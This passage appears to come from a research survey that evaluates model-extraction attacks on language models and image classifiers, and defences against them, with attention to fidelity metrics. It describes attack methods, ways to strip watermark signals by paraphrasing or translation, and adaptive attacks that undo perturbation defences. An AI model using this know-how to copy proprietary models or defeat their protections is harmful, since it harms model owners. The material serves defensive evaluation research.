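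The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over responses the victim generates. Researchers can therefore estimate it from a sample of the victim's responses, without listing every possible response.

*"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) used KL divergence to compare two ways of training Llama3-8B, a much smaller open model, to copy OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The first was ordinary training on the victim's responses. In the second, LoRD, the copy generates two responses, and the attack reinforces whichever one becomes more likely as the copy is trained on the victim's response.

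The victim returned probabilities for at most five tokens at each step, so the comparison left out the rest of the vocabulary. The table gives the results on test data. The rank correlation measures how similarly two models order the candidate tokens, and a value of 1 means the order is the same.

| Model | KL divergence from victim | Rank correlation with victim |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy | 0.471 | 0.680 |
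| Copy from ordinary training | 0.032 | 0.274 |
| Copy from LoRD | 0.033 | 0.640 |

Both methods reduced the divergence by about 93%. Liang and colleagues conclude from the low rank correlation that ordinary training imitates the victim poorly on new data. But the untrained copy had the highest correlation, so LoRD didn't improve the correlation either.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. Ordinary training left the copy's probabilities almost identical to the untrained model's, with a divergence of 0.001, yet apparently brought them far closer to the victim's. The figures are therefore at best weak evidence about either method.

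### Comparing repeated samples

If a service returns only text, researchers can still estimate the victim's distribution of answers by sending each prompt several times. *DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to identify which model a service is really running, and the method can also be applied to stolen copies.

It converts every response into a vector with a text encoder and measures the similarity of two responses on a scale from 0 to 1. For each prompt, it then computes a squared distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

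MMD² = (average similarity within the victim's responses) + (average similarity within the copy's responses) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

The final score averages this over the prompts. Because the comparison is made separately for each prompt, a copy can't score well just by matching the victim's overall mix of answers.

In the simplest case, the similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones. The first two terms are then the two models' self-agreements, and the third is twice their match rate. For the perfect copy, MMD is 0.52 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.52 = 0. For the copy that always answers A, it is 0.52 + 1 − 2 × 0.60 = 0.32. MMD ranks the copies correctly because it accounts for how much each model's answers vary.

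These values assume that the researcher knows the exact probabilities. With R responses from each model, Hu and colleagues prove that sampling noise raises the expected result:

expected MMD² = true MMD² + V(victim)/R + V(copy)/R

V measures how much a model's responses to the same prompt vary. In the simple case, V is 1 minus the self-agreement, which gives 0.48 for the victim.

| Responses per model | Perfect copy | Copy that always answers A |
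|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| No sampling noise | 0 | 0.32 |

With one response each, MMD repeats the mistake of exact match and prefers the wrong copy. With two, it already ranks them correctly.

A researcher with at least two responses per model can estimate the two noise terms and subtract them. The corrected score averages 0 for a perfect copy, though it can be negative in a single test. Hu and colleagues found that the correction sometimes helped and sometimes hurt when they matched an unknown model to the nearest known one, so their main method leaves it out. The estimate adds noise, and part of the correction is the same for every candidate, so that part can't change their ranking. The correction should be more useful for measuring fidelity, where the size of the distance matters.

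Repeating prompts improved identification. In a test with 30 models, a classifier given 80 responses from the model under examination was right 92.37% of the time when the responses came from 80 different prompts, and 99.77% of the time when they came from five prompts asked 16 times each.

Temperature can matter as much as the choice of model. In another test, Hu and colleagues used a distance that runs from 0 to 1 on 41 models. Lowering a model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved it 0.975 from its original position on average, while two models from the same family were 0.943 apart. Two batches of responses from the same model at the same temperature were still 0.728 apart, because each estimate used only 32 samples per prompt. Fidelity scores of this kind therefore require matching the temperatures and comparing the victim with itself to show what a perfect copy would score.

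### What theory guarantees

Liu and Moitra (2024) prove in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* that an attacker can copy certain language models to within any chosen total variation distance. The attacker sends the beginning of a text and receives a randomly sampled continuation.

The proof applies to models of low rank. For each length, there is a table with a column for every possible beginning of that length and a row for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of that continuation after that beginning. The model has rank S if, in each table, every column is a weighted sum of the same S or fewer columns. An attacker who learns the model's behaviour after S well-chosen beginnings of each length can then calculate its behaviour after all the others.

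The main obstacle is that small errors multiply as the copy generates longer text. Liu and Moitra's algorithm prevents this by correcting the copy's estimate at every step.

For a vocabulary of O tokens and texts of T tokens, the number of queries and the computing time are polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, the copy's total variation distance from the victim is at most η. If η is 0.01, the two models' chances of producing any particular kind of text, such as text containing an insult, differ by at most one percentage point.

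The distance covers everything the victim might write, weighted by how likely the victim is to write it. The copy could answer a prompt completely differently without breaking the guarantee if that prompt makes up less than 1% of the distribution. Extraction may also be impractical even if it is polynomial, because vocabularies are large and the rank of a real model could be enormous.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) makes a more realistic assumption by applying the rank condition to the logarithms of the probabilities and requiring it to hold only approximately. However, the attacker has to see the probability of every possible next token.

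The theorem still requires the approximation to improve much faster with rank than it does in practice. In OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion weights, the error shrank roughly as the rank to the power −0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes a rank about 1,000 times as high. A simplified version of the algorithm did copy a very small model, and the copy could write readable, if clumsy, children's stories.

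### Scoring the similarity of two texts

Many studies have only one response from each model and compare the two with BERTScore. It uses a language model to turn every token into a vector that depends on its context. BERTScore then matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities in both directions. A paraphrase can therefore score fairly well even if it shares few words with the original.

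One problem is that raw similarity scores fall in a narrow range. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from eight companies with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all scored between 0.889 and 0.951. Researchers can spread the scores out by setting the average for unrelated sentences to 0. If unrelated sentences average 0.85, a raw score of 0.90 becomes (0.90 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85), or 0.33. Texts less alike than the average unrelated pair get negative scores.

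Similarity in wording can also be a poor measure of whether two answers agree. Two solutions to a problem may be almost identical except for the final number, and a one-word answer can agree completely with a full explanation.

The reference text also affects what a score measures. Liang and colleagues define "fidelity" as the copy's score divided by the victim's, but they score both against a correct reference text, so the ratio measures functionality. With BERTScore, this ratio can make a copy seem to have nearly all of the victim's ability before the attack begins. In Czech-to-English translation, the victim scored 0.957 and the LoRD copy 0.906, a ratio of 95%, but the untrained copy already scored 0.868, a ratio of 91%. On BLEU-4, which counts shared sequences of up to four words, the ratio was 80% for the LoRD copy and 34% for the untrained one.

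### Six attacks on the same victim

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced MEA-Bench, a benchmark for comparing attacks under the same conditions. The victim was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and every copy started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model also from Meta. Each attack had 1,000 queries and received only text in response.

Accuracy is the average over six tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. Fidelity is the rescaled BERTScore between the copy's and the victim's responses to 3,000 other prompts, most of them real user requests. The victim was sampled at temperature zero, so it gave one answer per prompt. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences in a response that repeat an earlier one.

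| Attack | How the copy learns | Accuracy | BERTScore | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Trains on the victim's full responses | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | Trains only on the answers extracted from the responses | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | Trains on full responses to templates and follow-up questions | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| SODA | Starts from the SeqKD copy and learns to prefer the victim's responses to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
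| LoRD | Learns from its own responses, guided by the victim's | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | Learns to fool a second model that tries to tell its responses from the victim's | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

SeqKD and Model Leeching produced almost equally accurate copies, but Model Leeching's copy resembled the victim far less. That copy was trained on the victim's answers without the surrounding explanation, so it wasn't trained to write as the victim does.

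Losing the victim's form hardly affected overall accuracy because five of the six tests are multiple-choice. Liu and colleagues scored these by checking which option the copy assigned the highest probability, so the copy didn't have to write anything. The loss did lower accuracy on the sixth test, GSM8K, where the copy had to write out solutions to school mathematics problems. Model Leeching reached only 77.48% there, compared with 84.84% for SeqKD, but it made up the difference on two knowledge tests.

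Differences as small as those between SeqKD and SODA are weak evidence that one attack works better than another, because the published results include only one figure per attack and no measure of variation between training runs.

### Did the copies learn anything?

MEA-Bench's accuracy tables include neither the victim nor the untrained 8B model, so the results don't show how much the attacks added. The closest substitutes for the untrained model are the copies made with 100 queries. SeqKD processes its data in groups of 32, so with 100 queries it adjusts the copy only three or four times.

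The table gives accuracy first and BERTScore second.

| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% / 0.343 | 61.10% / 0.337 | 60.54% / 0.139 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% / 0.337 | 61.05% / 0.073 | 56.30% / −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% / 0.350 | 59.10% / 0.349 | 57.69% / 0.350 |
| SODA | 60.86% / 0.344 | 61.12% / 0.338 | 61.44% / 0.159 |

After 100 queries, all four copies had about the same accuracy and almost the same fidelity. Most likely, the 8B model had both from the start, because Meta had already trained it to answer questions much as the victim does. If so, the copies' accuracy barely measures theft, and Model Leeching mostly took away a resemblance that was already there.

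For image classifiers, more queries usually raise both scores. Here, a hundred times as many queries raised accuracy only for SODA, by less than a point, and raised no attack's fidelity. The SeqKD copy's repetition rose from 0.12 to 0.46 with 10,000 queries, which helps explain its lower BERTScore. This increase suggests a problem with the training, so the 10,000 responses may still contain useful information for copying the victim.

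### Defences in MEA-Bench

Liu and colleagues tested ten defences with a different pair of models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the victim and Qwen2.5-7B as the copy. The 7B model had not been trained to follow instructions, so it could improve more by copying the victim. They used three of the attacks, SeqKD, QEDKS and SODA, with 1,000 queries each.

Three defences alter the victim's responses to make them less useful for training. ADS had the largest effect when used against QEDKS, reducing the copy's accuracy from 63.34% to 59.83% and its BERTScore from 0.142 to −0.074. In the other eight combinations of defence and attack, accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points and sometimes rose. The SeqKD copy had a BERTScore of −0.019 even without a defence, so it hardly imitated the victim in the first place.

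Another three hide a statistical signal in the responses that a copy trained on them is meant to inherit. They changed accuracy by less than a point, as intended, but the signals were unreliable. One detector, Radioactivity, gave the QEDKS copy a p-value of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. A p-value that low should be strong evidence of training on marked text, but a copy trained on unmarked responses had almost the same one, so the detector was reacting to something other than the signal.

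Three more defences examine the queries: MMD (based on the same distance as DistDNA), SEAT and PRADA. MMD and SEAT flagged every batch of QEDKS queries, which come from templates and have an unusual distribution. PRADA flagged none of these batches. MMD flagged none of the SeqKD batches and SEAT flagged 5%; these batches consist mostly of real user requests.

The last defence, DuFFin, is designed to recognise a stolen model by how often its answers to 508 multiple-choice questions match the victim's. This is ordinary label agreement, and here the results do include the untrained copy.

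| Model | Agreement with victim |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (untrained copy) | 27.8% |
| SeqKD copy | 25.2% |
| SODA copy | 25.4% |
| QEDKS copy | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 36.0% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.5% |

After the attack, the SeqKD and SODA copies agreed with the victim slightly less than before, while QEDKS raised agreement by 19 points. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agreed with the victim most. This is the public version that the victim's developer had trained to follow instructions, and an attacker could have downloaded it without querying the victim.

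### Rewriting the stolen responses

An attacker who suspects a hidden signal can rewrite the responses before training on them. Liu and colleagues tried rewriting them with a paraphrasing model and by translating them into French and back, using the Llama models and SeqKD. The table gives accuracy and BERTScore for copies trained on responses with each type of signal.

| Signal | Not rewritten | Paraphrased | Translated and back |
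|---|---|---|---|
| ADFP | 60.29% / 0.325 | 56.67% / 0.140 | 48.86% / 0.035 |
| GINSEW | 56.31% / 0.376 | 56.17% / 0.167 | 51.11% / 0.047 |
| Radioactivity | 58.05% / 0.377 | 56.05% / 0.173 | 48.62% / 0.088 |

Paraphrasing cut fidelity by more than half but lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 points, and by almost nothing in the GINSEW case. Translation hurt both fidelity and accuracy. BERTScore is supposed to tolerate paraphrases, yet it fell sharply when the copy learned from them, so a good deal of what it measures here is probably wording and layout.

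The experiment provides little evidence on whether rewriting removes the signals, because the copies had barely picked them up. ADFP's detector found no signal even before rewriting. Radioactivity's p-value rose from 0.309 to 0.528 with paraphrasing and 0.797 with translation, but even 0.309 was not evidence of theft.

### When the reasoning is hidden

Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. Companies often show customers only a summary of it, partly because the full trace is valuable for training other models. Researchers can still measure a copy's fidelity to the victim's answers, but they need the original traces to measure its fidelity to the reasoning.

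Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, trained a model to reconstruct traces from what a victim reveals. They could check the reconstructions for DeepSeek-R1 because its real traces are public. The reconstructions scored 52.76 out of 100 for token overlap with the real traces, while traces from a general model without this training scored 35.36. Much of the overlap therefore comes from writing about the same problem.

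The overlap between two of R1's own traces for the same question would be a useful reference, because it would show how high a faithful reconstruction could score. Zhang and colleagues don't report it.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, they had only the answers, the summaries and the billed number of reasoning tokens, so they measured functionality. A small Llama model trained on the reconstructions solved 52.4% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics test, compared with 16.4% after training on the summaries and answers. The reconstructions were therefore useful, but this doesn't show that they resembled the victim's reasoning. In some of the experiments, training on reconstructions worked better than training on the real traces, perhaps because the reconstructions contained fewer dead ends. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and compares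 traces with the victim's own only for open models.

### Comparing agents over many steps

An agent is a language model that does a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. Comparing two agents' final results measures functionality, and comparing their steps can measure fidelity. But any agent that cancels a flight has to call the cancellation tool, so two agents sharing that step is no better evidence of copying than two classifiers agreeing on a correct label.

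Yang and colleagues therefore separate mandatory tools from optional ones. For each task, a tool is mandatory if every model that succeeded used it. Looking up a reservation before cancelling it, for example, is optional. They then count how often two agents make the same choice about optional tools. A second score compares the agents' habits, such as checking the result after making a change, and a third compares how they reuse information from earlier steps. The average of the three scores is called Action Graph Similarity.

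One test of the similarity score trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carrying out customer-service tasks. It then measured the trained model's similarity to Claude and to DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the training.

| Score | Compared with | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Graph Similarity | Claude (the victim) | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Action Graph Similarity | DeepSeek-R1 (control) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
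| Similarity of all tool calls | Claude (the victim) | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of all tool calls | DeepSeek-R1 (control) | 0.39 | 0.59 |

The simpler score for all tool calls rose almost as much for the control as for the victim, probably because the copy had become better at the tasks. Action Graph Similarity rose only for the victim. This is good evidence that the metric detects imitation, although it comes from a single copy.

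Among 16 models from other companies, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 (thinking) was the most similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It agreed with Claude on 82.6% of optional tool choices, slightly more than Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 (81.0%). The result fits Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude. But the other models also agreed with Claude on 68% to 80% of these choices, and similar training data or independent design decisions could account for some of Kimi's lead. The tasks covered only customer service for airlines, shops and telecom companies.

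Agreement is also hard to measure on long tasks, because once two agents take different steps, they face different situations. One early disagreement can therefore make everything after it look different. Researchers could give the copy the victim's history up to each step and compare only the next action. This would measure agreement in the same situations, but it wouldn't show whether the copy would have reached those situations on its own.

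## What do the two scores show about a defence?

A defence can make a stolen copy worse at the task, less like the victim, or both. In experiments on image classifiers from 2022 to 2026, the two scores mostly moved together, because a copy that agrees much less often with an accurate victim's labels is also less accurate. A fall in both scores is still weak evidence for a defence if the victim became less accurate, honest users lost information they needed, or the attacker could have ignored the altered outputs. One defence from 2026 cut a copy's accuracy from 81% to 52%, but it didn't hinder an attacker who used only the top class.

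### Altering the returned probabilities

A service could return only the top class, but some customers need to know how sure the model is. A self-driving car, for example, might act on a prediction only above a certain confidence. Many defences therefore still return probabilities but change them first. Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a general formula:

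served = N(a × clean + b × noise)

The clean probabilities are the model's original outputs, and the served probabilities are what the customer receives. a and b set the mix, and N rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. In the paper's own defence, called Deception, the noise lowers any probability above one half and raises the rest, but only when the model's top probability exceeds a threshold.

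Suppose the clean probabilities for a picture are 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for fox. If the noise is (0.30, 0, 0.70) and a and b are both 0.5, the service returns 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. The top class is still cat, but a copy trained on this answer learns to give fox a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.10. Defenders often cap the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes. Here it is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the largest possible value is 2.

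*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) defines the defender's aim as minimising the copy's accuracy while keeping the victim's accuracy above a threshold. This aim covers theft but not reconnaissance, where the attacker needs a copy that behaves like the victim. Measuring the copy's fidelity helps to show whether a defence also prevents reconnaissance.

If the victim is accurate, a competent copy will agree with it on most labels. For example, if the victim is 95% accurate and the copy is 90% accurate, both are correct on at least 85% of inputs, so they agree on at least that many. A defence is therefore more likely to produce a competent but unfaithful copy if fidelity is measured on probabilities rather than labels.

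### Clean or served outputs?

A defended victim has two sets of outputs, so a researcher can measure fidelity against either. The table compares two possible copies on the cat picture, using total variation distance (half the L1 distance).

| Copy's probabilities | Same label as clean and served outputs? | Distance from served | Distance from clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | Yes | 0 | 0.30 |
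| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | Yes | 0.30 | 0 |

The first copy imitates the service perfectly, while the second has recovered the model behind it. Both have the same label agreement, because the defence preserved the top class. The second copy scores lower when compared with the served probabilities, although its attacker stole more. To measure how much of the model leaked, researchers should compare a copy's probabilities with the victim's clean outputs. The defender can do this, but an attacker can't, because they see only the served outputs.

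If the defence changes the top class, label agreement also depends on whether the copy is compared with the service or with the model. With a = 0.25 and b = 0.75, the service would return 0.40, 0.05 and 0.55. A copy that predicts "fox" then agrees with the service but not with the model.

### Robust victims can be easier to copy

Some defences against other attacks change how easily a model can be stolen. Adversarial training, for example, adds correctly labelled adversarial images to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. Khaled and colleagues (2022) tested whether adversarial training also affects extraction.

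They trained ordinary and robust victims on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, then copied them with Knockoff Nets. The robust victims differed in the method used to make the adversarial images and the size of the alterations. The table shows an ordinary house-number victim and two of the eight robust ones, with each copy's accuracy first and its agreement second. PGD and FGSM stand for projected gradient descent and the fast gradient sign method.

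| | Ordinary victim | Robust victim (PGD, 0.10) | Robust victim (FGSM, 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's own accuracy | 96.14% | 96.47% | 96.37% |
| Copy, 15,000 queries | 57.17% / 57.50% | 65.39% / 65.83% | 61.48% / 61.85% |
| Copy, 25,000 queries | 71.65% / 72.01% | 76.26% / 76.76% | 75.52% / 76.03% |
| Copy, 50,000 queries | 84.29% / 84.84% | 85.72% / 86.28% | 84.07% / 84.62% |

With both 15,000 and 25,000 queries, the copies of all eight robust victims were better than the copy of the ordinary one. By 50,000 queries the advantage had almost disappeared, and the copy of one robust victim was slightly worse. More accurate victims permit higher fidelity, but accuracy can't explain much of the difference here because the victims' accuracies were within half a point of each other.

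Khaled and colleagues report that copies of robust victims reached up to 1.2 times the accuracy and agreement of copies of ordinary victims, with less than 0.75 times the queries. In the house-number results, the largest gain in either score was only about 1.14 times, at equal query budgets. The best copy made with 25,000 queries reached 78.12% accuracy, which was lower than the accuracy of the ordinary victim's copy at 50,000. The 1.2 figure presumably comes from another task or budget.

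The agreement scores add little to the accuracy scores. With 15,000 queries, the best robust victim raised the copy's accuracy by 8.22 points and its agreement by 8.33. The copy got better at reading house numbers, with almost no sign that it repeated more of the victim's mistakes. The researchers also found that copies of robust victims were more resistant to adversarial images, which neither score measures.

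This experiment used no output perturbation, so clean and served outputs were the same. Agreement always means agreement with the particular victim under attack.

### DivQAT: training the victim to diverge

A quantised model stores its weights with less precision, for example as 8-bit integers, so that it can run on a phone. DivQAT, which Khaled and colleagues published in December 2025, builds a defence into the training for this step. Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, a penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. DivQAT instead minimises

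loss = cross-entropy(correct labels, quantised model) − α × KL(quantised model ‖ original model)

Subtracting the KL divergence in the loss pushes the quantised model away from the original, while the cross-entropy term keeps it accurate. Raising α makes both the copy and the victim worse.

The table converts the published errors into accuracies. Each cell gives the result for ordinary quantisation-aware training, then for DivQAT.

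| Task | Victim | Knockoff Nets copy | DFME copy | MAZE copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.48% → 79.97% | 79.60% → 76.48% | 51.26% → 30.60% | 17.03% → 10.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.67% → 57.62% | 41.48% → 34.71% | 13.98% → 4.31% | 2.16% → 1.80% |
| Traffic signs | 92.77% → 93.12% | 49.82% → 47.97% | 65.13% → 35.24% | 16.05% → 6.75% |
| House numbers | 94.22% → 90.72% | 90.78% → 79.03% | 93.36% → 15.94% | 93.44% → 7.76% |

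With DivQAT, every copy became less accurate, but so did three of the four victims. Khaled and colleagues report that the victims lost at most 3.66 points of accuracy compared with the original, unquantised models, and call the change negligible in most cases. Compared with ordinary quantisation, which the owner would otherwise deploy, the largest loss is 6.05 points.

Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, propose testing whether a defence lowers the copy's accuracy by more than the victim's. If both fall by the same amount, the owner might as well deploy a worse model. Against Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10, DivQAT fails this test because the victim lost 4.51 points and the copy only 3.12. On CIFAR-100 the two losses were about equal, and on house numbers DivQAT passes easily.

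The older defence, Deception, sometimes offered a much better trade-off than DivQAT. On the ordinary quantised CIFAR-100 model, it reduced the Knockoff Nets copy to 34.72%, the same as DivQAT, but the victim lost 0.02 points instead of 6.05. Khaled and colleagues kept the L1 distance below 0.6 for both defences.

DivQAT did better against DFME and MAZE, which generate their own query images, but those attacks are erratic. MAZE's copy of an undefended house-number victim reached 93.44% when the owner had used ordinary quantisation-aware training, but only 50.10% when the owner had quantised the model after training. One large drop in such an attack's score is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

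Khaled and colleagues reported fidelity in charts of the disagreement between victim and copy under Knockoff Nets. Disagreement rose in most cases across four copy designs, and also rose with high values of α. For the other results, the accuracies limit what the agreement could have been. Under the DFME attack on house numbers, agreement must have fallen from at least 87.6% to at most 25.2%. Under Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10, agreement could have been anywhere from 64.1% to 95.1% without DivQAT and from 56.5% to 96.5% with it, so the accuracies alone don't show whether it rose or fell.

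Disagreement is measured against the defended victim. The defence is part of that model's weights, so the model has no separate clean output. The published scores don't show how closely a copy matches the original model, which may be the one the owner most wants to protect. The L1 distance is measured against a different model, the one produced by ordinary quantisation-aware training.

### ADS-C: keeping every label

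ADS-C adapts a defence for language models called antidistillation sampling. The defender trains a small model as a stand-in for the attacker's copy. For each query and class, the defence estimates whether a higher served probability would make the stand-in worse. The result, Δ, is positive if it would. The service then computes

log(served) = log(clean) + λ(x) × Δ

and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The strength λ(x) is as high as possible, up to a chosen maximum λ, without letting another class overtake the top one. Suppose cat has a clean probability of 0.70 and fox has 0.10, a gap of 1.95 in natural logarithms. If only fox gains on cat, at a rate of 10 per unit of strength, and the defence keeps a safety margin of 0.05, λ(x) can be at most (1.95 − 0.05)/10 = 0.19.

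The victim's accuracy therefore stays exactly the same. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, had already required defences to preserve the top class.

Ullah and Khojasteh tested ADS-C against an attacker who had the victim's 50,000 training images without their labels and sent each image to the victim once. They trained every copy three times, and the table shows the averages at λ = 3, the highest strength they used for ADS-C.

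| Task (victim accuracy) | Copy trained on | Copy accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (71.23%) | Clean probabilities | 47.34% | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-100 (71.23%) | ADS-C probabilities | 29.95% | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 (71.23%) | Top class only | 47.01% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 (92.70%) | Clean probabilities | 81.44% | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 (92.70%) | ADS-C probabilities | 51.80% | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10 (92.70%) | Top class only | 81.55% | not reported |

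Ullah and Khojasteh conclude that training on the defended probabilities makes the copy less faithful to the victim as well as less accurate. Raw agreement barely supports the claim about faithfulness, because it fell about as much as accuracy did (18 points against 17.4 on CIFAR-100, and 31 against 29.6 on CIFAR-10). Agreement corrected for the amount expected from independent mistakes gives more support. It fell from about 0.23 to 0.12 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.30 to 0.07 on CIFAR-10. But lower accuracy also limits the corrected score, which could have been at most 0.21 for the defended CIFAR-10 copy.

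The label-only attacker is the bigger problem. ADS-C never changes the top class, so this attacker gets identical training data with or without the defence, and neither score changes. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) had already pointed out this weakness in defences that alter probabilities. Even without the defence, the probabilities gave the attacker almost no advantage over labels. On CIFAR-10, the median probability outside the top class was less than one in a million. Ullah and Khojasteh regard the result as a success because the served probabilities have become worse training data than the labels. However, an attacker with even a hundred correctly labelled images could probably see that the copy trained on labels was better, and keep it.

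The defence has to return some wrong labels to hurt the label-only attacker. When Ullah and Khojasteh lifted the limit on λ(x) for a random tenth of CIFAR-100 inputs, that attacker's copy fell to 38.5%, a somewhat larger drop than the victim's 6.4 points.

Because ADS-C preserves labels, a copy's agreement score is the same whether it is measured against the clean or the served outputs. Without this constraint, the two scores could be very different. At λ = 3 on CIFAR-100, the unconstrained defence reduced the service's accuracy to about 7.2% and the copy's to 4.2%. With those accuracies, the copy could agree with the clean model on at most 33% of images but with the service on up to 97%.

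The paper also uses "served fidelity" to mean the KL divergence between clean and served probabilities. This measures how much the defence distorts the answers and doesn't involve the copy. Higher values mean more distortion.

### Honest users and attackers who adapt

A fair comparison of defences holds the victim's accuracy fixed, limits the harm to honest users, gives every attacker the same queries, and lets attackers adapt to the defence. Tang and colleagues did most of this in *ModelGuard*. They used several query and training strategies to attack a victim trained on Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs. All the defences in the table left the victim's accuracy at 85.67%. Those that alter the victim's output probabilities kept the L1 distance between the original and altered values to 1 or less.

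| Defence | Copy accuracy, plain attack | Highest copy accuracy | Highest fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.00% | 83.00% | 87.94% |
| MAD | 66.20% | 82.80% | 87.78% |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.02% | 80.83% | 85.00% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.72% | 75.17% | 79.05% |
| Top class only | 72.47% | 75.81% | 78.39% |

ModelGuard-W looks best against the plain attack, which trains on whatever the service returns. Stronger attackers undo the noise before training. One such attack simulates the defence on many possible clean answers, finds those that would produce the served answer, and averages them. Against MAD and ModelGuard-W, this restored nearly all of the copy's accuracy and fidelity.

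That attack is stronger than a real one, because Tang and colleagues searched only near the true clean answers, which an attacker wouldn't know. But a more realistic attack, training a network to remove the noise, still raised the copy's accuracy against MAD to 80.16%. It didn't help against ModelGuard-W, where discarding the probabilities gave the copy an accuracy of 72.47%.

ModelGuard-S is harder to undo because it returns the same probabilities for a group of similar answers, so the attacker can't tell which clean answer produced them. Its slight apparent advantage over the label-only service on accuracy can't be real, because an attacker can always reduce ModelGuard-S's answers to labels and then use the attack that reached 75.81%.

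ModelGuard-S mainly benefits honest users. Tang and colleagues tested whether customers could still use the probabilities to recognise images unlike the victim's training data. They measured the chance that a familiar image receives a higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. With labels alone, this chance is 50%, no better than guessing. With ModelGuard-S, it stayed at 80% or more for L1 limits up to 0.75.

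Defences for language models need the same scrutiny. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that a defence is meaningful only against a specified attacker. Allouah (2026) found in *The Distillation Game* that adaptive students recovered substantially more ability than ordinary tests suggested.
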